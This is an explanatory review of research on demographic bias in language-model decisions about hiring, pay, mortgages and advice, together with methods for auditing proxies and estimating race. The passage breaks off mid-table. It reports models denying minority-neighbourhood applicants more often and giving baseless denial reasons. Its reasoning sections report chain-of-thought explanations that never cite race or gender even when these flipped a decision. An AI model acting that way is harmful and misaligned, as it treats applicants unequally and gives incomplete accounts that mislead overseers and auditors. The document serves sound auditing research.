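A model that favors women in hiring may still suggest paying them less. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 separately how qualified a candidate was, whether they would hire the candidate, and what they would pay. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they generally rated women as more qualified. Yet all except GPT-4 and Gemini suggested lower pay for women on average. The pay gap was below 3 cents on the dollar across all industries.

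*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pay gap using 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. Five models, again mostly older ones, estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human-resources expert. In both roles, every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Differences between ethnic groups were less consistent.

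The male and female versions differed in name, title and pronouns, and also in stereotyped descriptions, such as "technical lead" for a man and "people manager" for a woman. To separate the effect of the name from that of the description, the researchers took 300 résumés and combined each kind of name with each kind of description. For DeepSeek in the recruiter's role, a male name added 1.5% to the salary and the male-coded description added 1.0%, which together make up the full gap of 2.5%. The male-coded description raised the estimate for all four models in this experiment. The name had a detectable effect for three of them in the recruiter's role, but only for Llama in the expert's. Since a description such as "technical lead" might be relevant to pay, the full gap probably overstates the effect of gender alone.

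The job advert can also change who has the advantage. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, had six open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The prompt stated the candidate's race or gender outright. Each job had one advert that stressed equal opportunity and another that used phrases associated with exclusion in elite hiring, such as "seamless cultural fit":

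| Candidate | Inclusive advert | "Cultural fit" advert |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi say the "cultural fit" adverts penalise candidates who are not White, because those candidates' scores fell furthest. But White candidates had the lowest average score with both kinds of advert. It would be more accurate to say that the inclusive adverts gave the other groups an advantage of more than a point, and the "cultural fit" adverts removed most of it.

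Whether women or men scored higher did depend on the advert's wording. Women scored higher than men (7.53 against 7.11) when adverts used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive", and slightly lower (6.72 against 6.85) when they used words such as "competitive" and "decisive".

### A mortgage test with real applications

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, found much larger gaps in lending, which disadvantaged minority neighbourhoods. They started from real home loan applications in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas that lenders had rejected in 2023. Each came from a census tract (a small statistical area) where at least half the residents were Black or Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian.

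For each application, the researchers looked in the same metropolitan area for a tract that was at least 70% White and whose income relative to the area was similar to that of the applicant's tract. They then made a second version of the application with the new tract's relative income and minority share, keeping the applicant's income, loan amount, ratio of debt to income, and ratio of loan to property value the same. They gave the resulting 8,373 pairs to four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

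Llama 3.1 8B denied the minority version significantly more often than the White version for all 15 combinations of state and ethnic group. The average gap was 12.0 percentage points. The largest was 20.6 points for Hispanic tracts in New York, where the model denied about 55% of the minority versions and 34% of the White ones. A version of Llama adapted for finance still had an average gap of 8.8 points, so specialised training did not remove the gap. The average gap was 4.1 points for Qwen2.5 7B and only 0.6 for Mistral 7B.

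These figures show that the models react to information about a neighbourhood, but they are a poor guide to what a lender's system would do:

- The prompt stated the tract's minority share outright, as a percentage. A model that had only an address would first have to infer the area's make-up, so the test gives little evidence about hidden proxies.
- Tract income also changed slightly, within a tolerance of 10%. The researchers did not measure the effect of each change separately.
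- The prompt had no credit score, savings or employment history, which may have led the models to give more weight to the neighbourhood.
- The models are small and, by late 2026, old. The researchers also used a chat format that three of them had not been trained on.

All the applicants had already failed with a real lender, so the size of the gap may be different among stronger applicants.

### Reasons for denial

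When a model denied a loan, it also had to choose from nine standard reasons that American lenders report. Agarwal and colleagues compared these reasons only when the model had denied both versions of an application, so any difference was between two denials of the same applicant. The minority version usually received more reasons. Mistral 7B, which had almost no gap in its decisions, gave an average of 3.47 reasons for Hispanic tracts in New York and 2.56 for the matched White tracts.

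Some of the added reasons had no basis in the application:

| Reason | Model and tracts | Minority version | White version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral | Llama 3.1 8B, Hispanic, New York | 39.7% | 25.4% |
| Credit history | Finance version of Llama, Black, Georgia | 52.6% | 45.9% |
| Insufficient cash | Finance version of Llama, Hispanic, New York | 35.3% | 18.0% |
| "Other" | Mistral 7B, Hispanic, New York | 51.3% | 7.7% |

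Both versions had the same loan-to-value ratio, so the applicant's collateral had not changed, and the prompt contained nothing about credit history. The models did not seem to be copying the lenders either, since their reasons overlapped only modestly with those the real lender had given. For three of the four models, the overlap was usually slightly smaller for the minority version.

Unequal reasons can harm an applicant even when the decision is the same. An applicant rejected for high debts knows what to change before applying again, or what to dispute if the figure is wrong, but the reason "other" doesn't give them this information. American lending rules require a lender to state specific reasons, so a model that often chooses "other" could also create a legal problem for a lender that uses it.

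### Dialect and conversation topics

A language model's output can depend on a writer's dialect even if the text doesn't mention race. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English or Standard American English and asked for judgements about the speaker. In one version of the test, the two texts had the same meaning. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder trial, they also chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in that dialect.

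Larger models were no less biased. Training on human feedback widened the gap between what models expressed openly about Black people and what they associated with the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that this training taught the models to hide racist attitudes. A less loaded description is that it changed how the models responded to open mentions of race but not to dialect.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 2,019 pairs of tweets and three newer models, which rated each tweet for traits such as intelligence and politeness. Tweets in African American English again received worse ratings. The difference grew when the models saw both tweets together, which is closer to ranking a shortlist than to judging one applicant at a time. It grew further when the prompt named the dialect. This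 seems to conflict with the earlier finding that open cues produce less bias, but post-training may cover only prompts that name a person's race, not those that name a dialect.

The topics a person discusses can matter too. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added a question, such as what salary to ask for in a new job, to the end of thousands of real conversations between people and chatbots. They compared three open models' answers across groups defined by age, gender, ethnicity and other traits. Statistically significant differences in recommended salary between groups were at most $571, while the recommendations for two individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000.

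The conversation's topic was the best predictor of the advice. People who had talked about luxury travel got higher salary recommendations, and people who had talked about a tight budget or looking for a job got lower ones. Younger users talk about job searches more often, which partly explains their slightly lower recommendations.

The models probably did not work out who the users were. When the researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a larger model, to guess users' traits, it did better than always naming the most common group for only two of the seven traits. Topic is still a weak proxy under the working definition, because it carries some information about age and the advice depends on it. It would probably not count as a proxy on Prince and Schwarcz's account, since nothing suggests that it affects the advice because of its link to age. Topic explains only part of the group differences, since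 adding it to the statistical model reduced the influence of users' traits by about 14%.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

The simplest remedy is an instruction in the prompt, and in these studies it was unreliable. Agarwal and colleagues tried three. One told the model to obey fair-lending law, another told it to ignore the neighbourhood's make-up, and the last told it to act as a compliance examiner. These are the average gaps in denial rates, in percentage points:

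| Model | No instruction | Obey the law | Ignore the neighbourhood | Act as an examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Finance version of Llama | 8.8 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

The most specific instruction worked best for Llama 3.1 8B, but it left almost half the gap. Telling the model to ignore the neighbourhood also led it to cite credit history more often for minority tracts in 10 of the 15 combinations of state and group. It had not done this without an instruction.

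Without an instruction, the vague reason "other" was significantly more common for minority tracts in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and group. That number rose to 35 when the models were told to obey the law and to 29 when they were given the examiner's role, but fell to 15 when they were told to ignore the neighbourhood. Naming the forbidden information may therefore be safer than appealing to fairness in general. The unfamiliar chat format could have weakened all three instructions, because it can change how closely a model follows them.

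In Karvonen and Marks's study, one instruction told models not to discriminate for or against historically disadvantaged groups. When the prompt included this instruction and Meta's details, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o still favoured Black candidates by 7 to 11 points. Every prompt contained some instruction, so the study can't show whether the gap would have been larger without one.

Indirect approaches did no better. In Keita and colleagues' study, the role of a senior expert trained in ethics or fairness significantly narrowed the pay gap in seven of 15 comparisons with the ordinary recruiter's role and widened it in two. Gerszberg and colleagues added a sentence about diversity, equity and inclusion, or asked for reasons, and neither consistently reduced bias. Neplenbroek and colleagues told models not to base their advice on the user's characteristics, which helped only with political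 questions. That would be expected if the advice depends on the topic of conversation and the model has not inferred anything about the user.

### Why the direction differs

Llama 3.1 8B took part in several of these studies, so the choice of model cannot explain why their results differ:

| Study | Cue | Task | Result for Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Black or White name | Invite to an interview? | Favours Black candidates by 3.0 points |
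| Agarwal and colleagues | Minority share of the neighbourhood | Approve a mortgage? | Denies minority versions more often, by 12.0 points |
| Kondapally and colleagues | Dialect | Rate a tweet for character traits | Rates African American English less favourably |

One common explanation is that post-training makes models careful about race when it is easy to recognise, but not when the cue is subtle. This fits the contrast between names and dialect, but it fits the other results less well. An alumni network is a fairly subtle cue, yet it helped candidates from Howard and Morehouse. The mortgage prompt gave the minority share as a number, and a higher share still counted against applicants.

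A racial cue's meaning in context may affect a model's decision more than how obvious the cue is. Membership of Howard University's alumni network suggests a Black professional with a degree, and post-training may have taught models to avoid rejecting such a person. A neighbourhood's minority share, listed between the loan's terms and the decision, looks like another risk factor. This explanation is speculative, because none of the studies tested the same cue in both hiring and lending.

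The same cue can have different effects in different tasks. Some models preferred to hire women but offered them less pay. Developers have probably worked hardest to prevent discrimination against women and Black people in hiring, whereas salary estimates may simply reproduce pay differences in the training text. The effect also depends on the prompt, and adding a company description or changing an advert's wording could create, remove or reverse a gap. The model's age matters too, at least for OpenAI's models, which favoured White names in 2023 but slightly favoured Black names by 2024.

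## Testing a model for proxies

A paired test shows whether a cue changes a decision, but the tester has to think of the cue first. An auditor with access to the model, its data and the applicants' protected traits can search for proxies more systematically, by examining the model's internal calculations, its inputs or the reasons for individual decisions. These methods find proxies that simpler checks miss, but each misses others. They also require knowing each applicant's group, which lenders often have to guess.

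For decades, American lenders have checked their models for proxies. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about these checks. Reviewers typically ask whether each input has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, and then whether it correlates strongly with a protected trait. Regulators have never specified how strong a correlation is too strong. According to one engineer, firms mostly test for race and sex, although the law protects other traits too.

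### Proxies inside a program

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, treat a trained model as a program and search its intermediate calculations for proxies. A decision tree, for example, contains conditions such as "is the postcode one of these two?", and an auditor can examine each condition separately. The method needs the program and a dataset that includes the protected trait. It flags any part of the program that scores above a chosen threshold on each of two measures.

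The first measure is association with the trait:

association = 1 − [H(part | trait) + H(trait | part)] / H(part, trait)

H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. The association is 1 if the part and the trait each determine the other, and 0 if they are independent. The other measure, influence, is how often the model's output changes when the auditor replaces the part's value for one person with its value for another person chosen at random and leaves everything else unchanged.

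Suppose a city has four equally common postcodes, two with only White residents and two with only Black residents. A condition that picks out the two Black postcodes has an association of 1 with race, while one that picks out one White and one Black postcode has an association of 0. The full postcode scores 0.5, because it determines a person's race, but their race still leaves two possible postcodes. Datta and colleagues measure association in both directions because almost any trait can be predicted from enough inputs combined, so a one-way measure would flag most models as using proxies.

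The method can find a proxy even when outcomes are equal across groups. In a version of one of the paper's examples, a bank approves people in White postcodes who are keen to borrow, and people in Black postcodes who are not keen and will probably decline the loan. If half of each group is keen, the bank approves 50% of both groups, so comparing approval rates doesn't reveal the proxy. But the condition that identifies Black postcodes has an association of 1 with race. Its influence is 0.5, because replacing a person's value for that condition with a random person's changes it half the time, and each change reverses the decision.

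Datta and colleagues tried the method on Adult, a dataset of about 48,000 people that fairness researchers often use. They treated a predicted income above $50,000 as a loan approval and trained a decision tree without gender as an input. The tree's first split used relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife", and the method flagged it. On a much smaller Japanese credit dataset, the first split was on whether the applicant was jobless. This split was more closely associated with gender than the final decisions were (0.020 against 0.005), but a lender could defend it as relevant to repayment, and the method relies on a person to judge that defence.

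An outsider who can only submit applications and observe decisions can't use this method. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of proxy use based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements. One requirement is that replacing a trait with a calculation that predicts it perfectly should still count as using the trait. But simplifying the program can make that calculation cancel out. Their definition avoids this problem by depending on how the program is written, so a lender could hide a proxy by rewriting the program to spread it across several parts.

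The search can also miss many weak proxies scattered through a program. The number of parts to check can grow exponentially, and deep networks are too large to search this way.

### Weak proxies in linear models

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, solve the problem of scattered proxies for linear models. An auditor can form a *component* by keeping any fraction of each term in the model's weighted sum, from none to all of it:

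P = α₁β₁x₁ + α₂β₂x₂ + … + αₙβₙxₙ, with every α between 0 and 1

The β's are the model's weights. A component's association is its squared correlation with the trait. Its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the model's predictions. Influence uses variance because, if another person's value is swapped in for the component, the expected squared change in the prediction is proportional to the component's variance.

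The earlier lending example had 100 weak flags, each true for 60% of group B and 40% of group A. If a model gives them equal weight, each flag has an association of 0.04 and an influence of 0.002, while their sum has an association of 0.81 and an influence of 1. Yeom and colleagues advise against thresholds much above 0.05. At 0.05, every flag would pass on its own, but their sum would not.

100 flags have too many combinations to test one by one, so the researchers treat the search as a geometry problem. They represent each term as an arrow whose length is its standard deviation. The smaller its angle to the trait's arrow, the higher its correlation with the trait. A proxy is a long arrow that points in almost the same direction as the trait's arrow, or almost the opposite direction. Finding the longest such arrow exactly can be difficult, but an approximate method that overestimates its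 length took less than a second on real data. If the overestimate is below the threshold, the model has no proxy, but if it is above, the result may be a false alarm.

They applied the method to two datasets about crime:

- **Chicago's Strategic Subject List.** Police used this model to estimate people's risk of being involved in a shooting. Without access to the model, the researchers trained a linear copy that explained about 80% of the variation in its scores. It had only weak proxies for race. At an association of 0.05 or more, the largest influence they found was below 0.01.
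- **Communities and Crimes.** A model with 90 inputs predicted violent crime in 1,994 American communities. The trait was the difference between a community's Black and White population shares. The researchers found a component using 58 inputs with an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. The best single input had an association of only 0.73.

Another component of the second model had an influence of 14.5, meaning that its variance was 14.5 times that of the predictions. Other inputs cancelled most of that variation, so such figures need careful interpretation. For example, two nearly identical columns with weights of 10 and −9 together have about the same effect as one column with a weight of 1, but the first term alone has an influence of about 100.

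The method also lets an auditor exempt an input from the test if its use is justified. In the Chicago model, exempting gang membership left no component with an association of 0.033 or more, so much of the proxy use came from that input. But if police had recorded gang membership in a biased way, the exemption would hide that bias.

### Pockets of group members

A feature can reveal group membership for a few people but provide little information about everyone else's. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* proposes a *distributional proxy test* for such features. Its author, Nirek Sharma, works for the lender Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

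The test needs only the values of one feature and each person's group membership:

1. Divide the feature's values into regions. Each category can be a region, and a numeric feature can be split into, say, ten equal-sized bins.
2. Calculate the share of group members in each region.
3. Flag the feature if the highest share reaches a threshold T.

The threshold depends on the group's share of the population, p, and on the required strength of evidence, B. The evidence from a region is the number of times as common its values are among group members as among everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone in the region belongs to the group are B times the group's overall odds, p/(1 − p). Converting these odds to a share gives

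T = Bp / (1 − p + Bp)

With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and about 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would be much harder to reach for the smaller group, because B would have to be about 614.

Sharma compared the test with common measures of association on simulated data in which the group made up 20% of the population, giving a threshold of 0.826:

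| Feature | Highest share found by the test | Mutual information | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group share rises smoothly with the feature | 0.89 | 0.263 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Members concentrated in one tenth of the values, near the middle | 0.86 | 0.126 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| A revealing value that 1% of people have | 0.85 | 0.012 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Correlation misses the small range of revealing values in the middle because members and non-members of the group have almost the same average value. Mutual information measures how much the feature reveals about membership on average across the population, so a value that only 1% of people have adds little, however revealing it is. Datta and colleagues' association measure is a rescaled form of mutual information, so it would have the same problem.

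In the Adult data, the test flagged work in private households as a proxy for being female. Only 242 people had this occupation, but 94% of them were women. Mutual information can be misleading, however. Asian or Pacific Islander race had higher mutual information with being born in the United States than with being born in China, India or Vietnam. Being born in the United States was informative mainly because it made membership of the group less likely.

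The lower threshold for small groups has a drawback. The test flagged birth in the Dominican Republic as a proxy for the race category "Other", although only 20% of the 103 people born there were in that category. The category made up 0.8% of the data, so the threshold was 13.7%. Birth there is strong statistical evidence of being in the category, but a lender that treated everyone born there as a member would misclassify four out of five of them.

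Small regions can also reach the threshold by chance, especially when the auditor picks the highest of many shares, so Sharma recommends using the lower end of a confidence interval and leaving out very small regions. Choosing B still requires judgement. Sharma suggests comparing flagged features with ones that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, but this could carry existing practice into the new test.

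The test's largest gap is that it misses proxies formed by combinations of features. Having one 60/40 flag gives evidence of 1.5 (60% divided by 40%), far below the threshold of 19, and lacking it divides the odds by 1.5. If the flags are independent within each group, someone with 54 of the 100 flags has combined evidence of 1.5⁵⁴⁻⁴⁶, or about 26. If the two groups are equally large, that person has a 96% chance of belonging to group B, yet the test would identify none of the 100 features as a proxy. The test also doesn't examine the model, so it measures proxy capacity but can't establish proxy use.

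### Logical explanations of single decisions

A rejected applicant may care more about whether a proxy affected their own case than about the model as a whole. In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) look for a minimal set of features that guarantees a decision whatever the person's other features are. They demonstrate this on German credit data reduced to ten yes-or-no features, using a single-layer neural network translated into logical formulas.

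The procedure starts with all ten of an applicant's features and leaves out one at a time. A solver, a program that works with logical formulas, checks whether any possible applicant with the remaining features would get a different decision. If so, the feature goes back in, and otherwise it stays out. For a woman called Hawa, whom the model rated a good credit risk, the result was her age, her account balance, the short duration of her last loan and its purpose, a car. Gender was unnecessary. (Testing the features in a different order can produce a different explanation.)

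To find proxies, the auditor adds rules about which kinds of people exist. Sonna and Grastien's data contained no single woman borrowing for a car, so they added the rule that no such person exists. Another applicant, Yahya, received an explanation that included being single and borrowing for a car, but not gender. Under the rule, this explanation could apply only to men, so Sonna and Grastien classify it as a factor in proxy discrimination. This resembles the "exact correspondence" that UK judges look for, because everyone who fits the explanation has the same protected trait.

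The example also shows how fragile such rules are. Hawa is listed as a single woman borrowing for a car, a combination the rule excludes. One applicant like her would stop Yahya's explanation from counting as a proxy, even if 99% of the people who fitted it were men. The method also finds no proxies if none of the rules includes the protected trait. A decision counts as biased only if all its minimal explanations are biased, but Sonna and Grastien show only one minimal explanation for Yahya's.

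Sonna and Grastien still judge Yahya's decision to be fair, because they found a matching explanation for women. It leads to the same rating from the same age, savings and loan-duration features, without the single status. This distinguishes the use of a proxy from unequal treatment, but the auditor has to decide which explanations match across groups. The method is a proof of concept, and Sonna and Grastien leave tests on larger datasets to future work.

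### When the lender does not know applicants' race

American lenders must record applicants' race for mortgages but generally may not collect it for other loans. Auditors therefore often estimate it from surname and address, using *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding*. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and an area is home to 0.03% of all Black Americans and 0.01% of all White Americans. A Black American is then three times as likely as a White American to live in the area, so the odds that a resident with that surname is Black rise from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1, a 75% chance. The method assumes that surname and address are independent among people of the same race, which is not quite true, since relatives often live near each other.

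Uncertain estimates of group membership can make the distributional test miss a proxy. Sharma gives the example of estimates that average 0.9 for group members and 0.1 for everyone else. A region where 95% of people are members will then appear to be only 86% members (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1), below the 95% threshold. An auditor who knows how accurate the estimates are can lower the threshold to compensate. But this correction works only if the errors are unrelated to the feature under test, so it fails for postcodes when the estimates use addresses.

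Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, measured the effect on price comparisons. They used records of 1,851,858 North Carolina voters who had reported their race, and matched each voter to the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age, gender and zip code. They then estimated each voter's race from first name, surname and address, and assigned the voter to the most likely group.

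The paper gives the accuracy for Black voters as 73.9%, but this is the share of people labelled Black who were Black. Of the 433,825 Black voters, only 65% received the right label, and 140,072 were labelled White. The table shows how much more each group paid than White voters, in dollars a month:

| Group | Self-reported race | Expected from mislabelling alone | Estimated race | Self-reported race, with controls | Estimated race, with controls |
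|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 | 1.74 | 2.27 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

The controls are age, gender, and the zip code's income, poverty and unemployment.

Mislabelling alone should shrink the gaps, because it mixes the groups. If each voter paid the true average for their own group, people labelled Black would pay on average only $2.08 more than the true White average, because many of them are White. People labelled White would pay $0.37 more than that average, because some of them belong to groups with higher premiums. The gap between the two labelled groups would then be $1.71, well below the true gap of $2.66.

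The gap with estimated race was $3.42, or 29% too large. The method tends to assign people to the predominant group in their area, so it often labels Black voters in mostly White areas as White and White voters in mostly Black areas as Black. Estimated race therefore follows neighbourhood more closely than actual race does, which makes the gap look larger because premiums depend on neighbourhood. The overestimate may be unusually large here, since the premiums varied only by zip code, age and gender. Even so, Xin and colleagues cite earlier lending studies that found errors in both directions, so an auditor can't assume that estimated race makes gaps look smaller.

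A trusted third party could instead hold people's real demographic data and run the tests without showing the data to the company. Another alternative is to report the full range of gaps consistent with the available information. Regulators have nevertheless moved towards testing with estimated race. A 2023 draft rule in Colorado would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from names and addresses, and to investigate gaps above a set size. New York's 2024 guidance also allows insurers to infer protected traits using accepted statistical methods.

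A 2014 paper from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, encouraged many lenders to estimate race so they could test their models. Black and colleagues found that lenders tested mainly because of regulators' inspections, more than the threat of lawsuits. The bureau has since removed liability for disparate impact from its main fair-lending regulation, although courts have consistently found that the underlying statute still prohibits it. Lenders therefore have less reason to fear inspections, and one lawyer told the researchers that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review".

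## Do learned models expose discrimination or hide it?

One of the main advantages of a lending model over a loan officer is that anyone with access can run it again on an altered application. A lender that stops testing its model gives up this advantage. Some scholars argue that being able to rerun a model makes discrimination easier to prove. Others argue that a model makes discrimination look neutral and statistical. Either side can be right, depending on who can test the model. The reasons language models give for their decisions often leave out factors that changed the outcome, so testing is still necessary.

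### The case that models expose discrimination

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) starts from how hard it is to prove that a person has discriminated. A manager may lie about why they rejected someone, or may not know. Saying that the successful candidates seemed like "good workers" could mean almost anything. No one can reliably find out what the manager would have decided if an applicant had been of a different race.

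Statistics about human decisions often don't settle an individual case. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago made-up résumés, half with White-sounding names and half with Black-sounding ones. The résumés with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. This is strong evidence of discrimination in general, but it doesn't show that a particular employer discriminated against a particular applicant. For a similar reason, the US Supreme Court rejected statistics about race and the death penalty in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). An investigator could instead compare similar people who applied to the same firm, but if the firm has hired ten people in five years and 20 qualifications might matter, there will be too few similar applicants to compare.

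Kleinberg and colleagues divide a machine-learning system into two programs. The *screener* scores each applicant, and the *trainer* builds the screener from data. They accept that nobody can tell what a screener will do by reading its code, but an investigator can run it, change one detail of an application and see how the decision changes. An investigator who also has the trainer can examine the choices people made in setting it up, including which outcome to predict, which inputs to provide and which past cases to learn from.

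An auditor can run experiments on a model that are not possible with a human manager. Suppose a firm's model recommends 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants for interview. The auditor changes the recorded sex on every application and finds that it accounts for only one percentage point of the ten-point gap. The auditor then retrains the model to predict sales instead of managers' ratings, and the gap falls to four points. Most of the gap therefore came from the decision to predict managers' ratings, which the firm can now be asked to defend. The rest may reflect differences in experience that arose before anyone applied.

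In *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) attribute this advantage to algorithms having to be far more specific than people. They also accept that algorithms, as currently used, can increase the risk of discrimination.

### The case that models hide it

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2014; published 2016) argue that discrimination by a model usually emerges from the data without any programmer choosing it. There may be no prejudiced manager or incriminating memo, so the source of the problem can be unusually hard to find or to explain to a court.

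An employer that uses a model also has a ready defense against a disparate-impact claim, because models are trained to find correlations that predict the chosen outcome, and accurate prediction can count as a business justification. Barocas and Selbst conclude that employment law "would appear to bless" the use of such a model, even where the correlations reflect past prejudice.

*Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, uses the example of Evolv, a company that predicted how soon employees would quit. One of its best predictors was the distance between home and work. Evolv recognised that this distance could correlate strongly with race, because American cities are racially segregated, and removed it from the model. Other companies kept it. An applicant rejected by one of those companies could receive an accurate,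 neutral-sounding explanation and would have no obvious reason to suspect that race was involved.

An employer could also hide discrimination on purpose, by searching the data for an obscure proxy and then basing decisions on it. Barocas and Selbst call this *masking*. They consider it less urgent than unintentional discrimination, because employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from going to such expense to hide it. Kleinberg and colleagues start from the same difficulty of proof.

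*Discrimination by Database* (Grimmelmann, 2014), a review of a draft of the essay, describes how individual acts of discrimination "dissolve into the dataset". Once a model has learned from thousands of past decisions, nobody may be able to say which of them were prejudiced. *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* (Ajunwa) adds that employers often adopt automated decision-making to remedy human bias, but that in some cases automation has reproduced and amplified it.

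### What each side assumes

| Position | Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Models expose discrimination | The developer stores the model, the training program and the data | The system retrains constantly and nobody keeps the old versions |
| Models expose discrimination | Outsiders can obtain these and experiment with them | The company keeps them secret |
| Models expose discrimination | The tester knows which inputs to change | The model responds to a cue that nobody suspects |
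| Models hide discrimination | The bias arises without anyone intending it | A developer knowingly picks a proxy and leaves a record of the choice |
| Models hide discrimination | Courts accept accurate prediction as a justification | A court demands more, or the plaintiff finds a less harmful alternative |
| Models hide discrimination | The people affected can't examine the model | They, or someone acting for them, can test it |

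Most of these assumptions concern laws and institutions, not the models, so the two positions are compatible. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require companies to store every component and make it available, and they warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect. Barocas and Selbst accept that data mining can limit the influence of individual prejudice. A 2016 White House report, quoted in *Locked Out by Big Data* (2020), said that big data could help to detect discrimination, but that careless use could mask it.

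Kleinberg and colleagues' argument applies only partly to language models. Anyone who can use a language model can run thousands of altered applications through it. But an employer that uses a general-purpose model rarely has its training data. Nobody trained the model to predict a particular outcome such as sales, so an investigator can't ask whether that outcome was a sensible choice. Companies can also resist disclosure, as Workday did when it successfully withheld its test data.

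### Reading a model's reasoning

Unlike earlier screening programs, language models can write out a *chain of thought*, the reasoning that comes before an answer. If this were a reliable record of how the model reached its decision, an auditor could look for discrimination by reading it.

Karvonen and Marks checked this in the hiring tests where adding realistic details had produced gaps in favour of Black and female candidates. For conditions with a statistically significant gap, they ran a keyword search on the explanations from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, and had GPT-4o review them. The explanations never mentioned race or gender.

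Earlier research had suggested that models trained to reason at length might describe their decisions more faithfully, so Karvonen and Marks also tested Claude Sonnet 4 with its reasoning mode on. In this test, it invited Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the name and pronouns changed the decision for 63 résumés, and the model's reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender for any of them.

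They suggest that written reasoning may be more reliable on hard problems, where a model needs the intermediate steps to reach the answer. Screening a résumé doesn't require these steps, since most résumés contain enough strengths and weaknesses to support either decision. The instruction against bias in every prompt may also have discouraged the model from mentioning race without stopping race from affecting the decision.

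### An automated search for unstated biases

Karvonen and Marks knew what they were looking for. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a program that also comes up with the factors to test. It looks for *unverbalised biases*, which are factors that shift a model's decisions but that its written reasoning rarely cites. The program needs only a set of applications and the ability to submit them to the model:

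1. **Proposing concepts.** The program sorts the applications into ten clusters and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications and suggests concepts that might affect a decision, such as the applicant's religion. It doesn't see any of the tested model's answers.
2. **Writing the variations.** Another language model writes two versions of each application, one that adds or strengthens the concept and one that removes it. A further model checks whether anything else has changed. This check eliminated 42% of the proposed concepts.
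3. **Dropping what the reasoning already cites.** The tested model decides on the original applications. If its reasoning cites a concept as grounds for the decision in more than 30% of responses, the program drops that concept.
4. **Testing the rest.** The tested model decides on both versions of about 200 applications, and the program then adds larger batches. It stops early if the evidence for an effect is already strong or if an effect has become very unlikely, which saves about a third of the cost.

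The concept is an unverbalised bias if it meets two conditions:

- Split decisions favour one version over the other by more than chance would explain, according to McNemar's test.
- The reasoning cites the concept in at most 30% of the pairs with split decisions.

The program usually tests between 30 and 190 concepts per model, so some would pass an ordinary significance test by luck. To prevent this, it divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of concepts tested. With 100 concepts, a difference counts as significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 0.05% of the time.

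Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" descriptively, for any systematic shift in decisions. The person using the program has to judge whether a shift is unfair.

### Results in hiring, lending and admissions

They tested seven models from 2025 on the résumés that Karvonen and Marks had used, on 2,500 artificial loan applications and on 1,500 artificial university applications. The program reported 52 unverbalised biases, though many of these are different ways of testing the same thing, such as changing a first name or changing pronouns. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, with an average of 3.4. These are five examples:

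| Task | Model | Version that did better | Difference in acceptance rate | How often the reasoning cited the factor when the decision flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Claude Sonnet 4 | Ethnic minority | 6.0 points | 1.7% |
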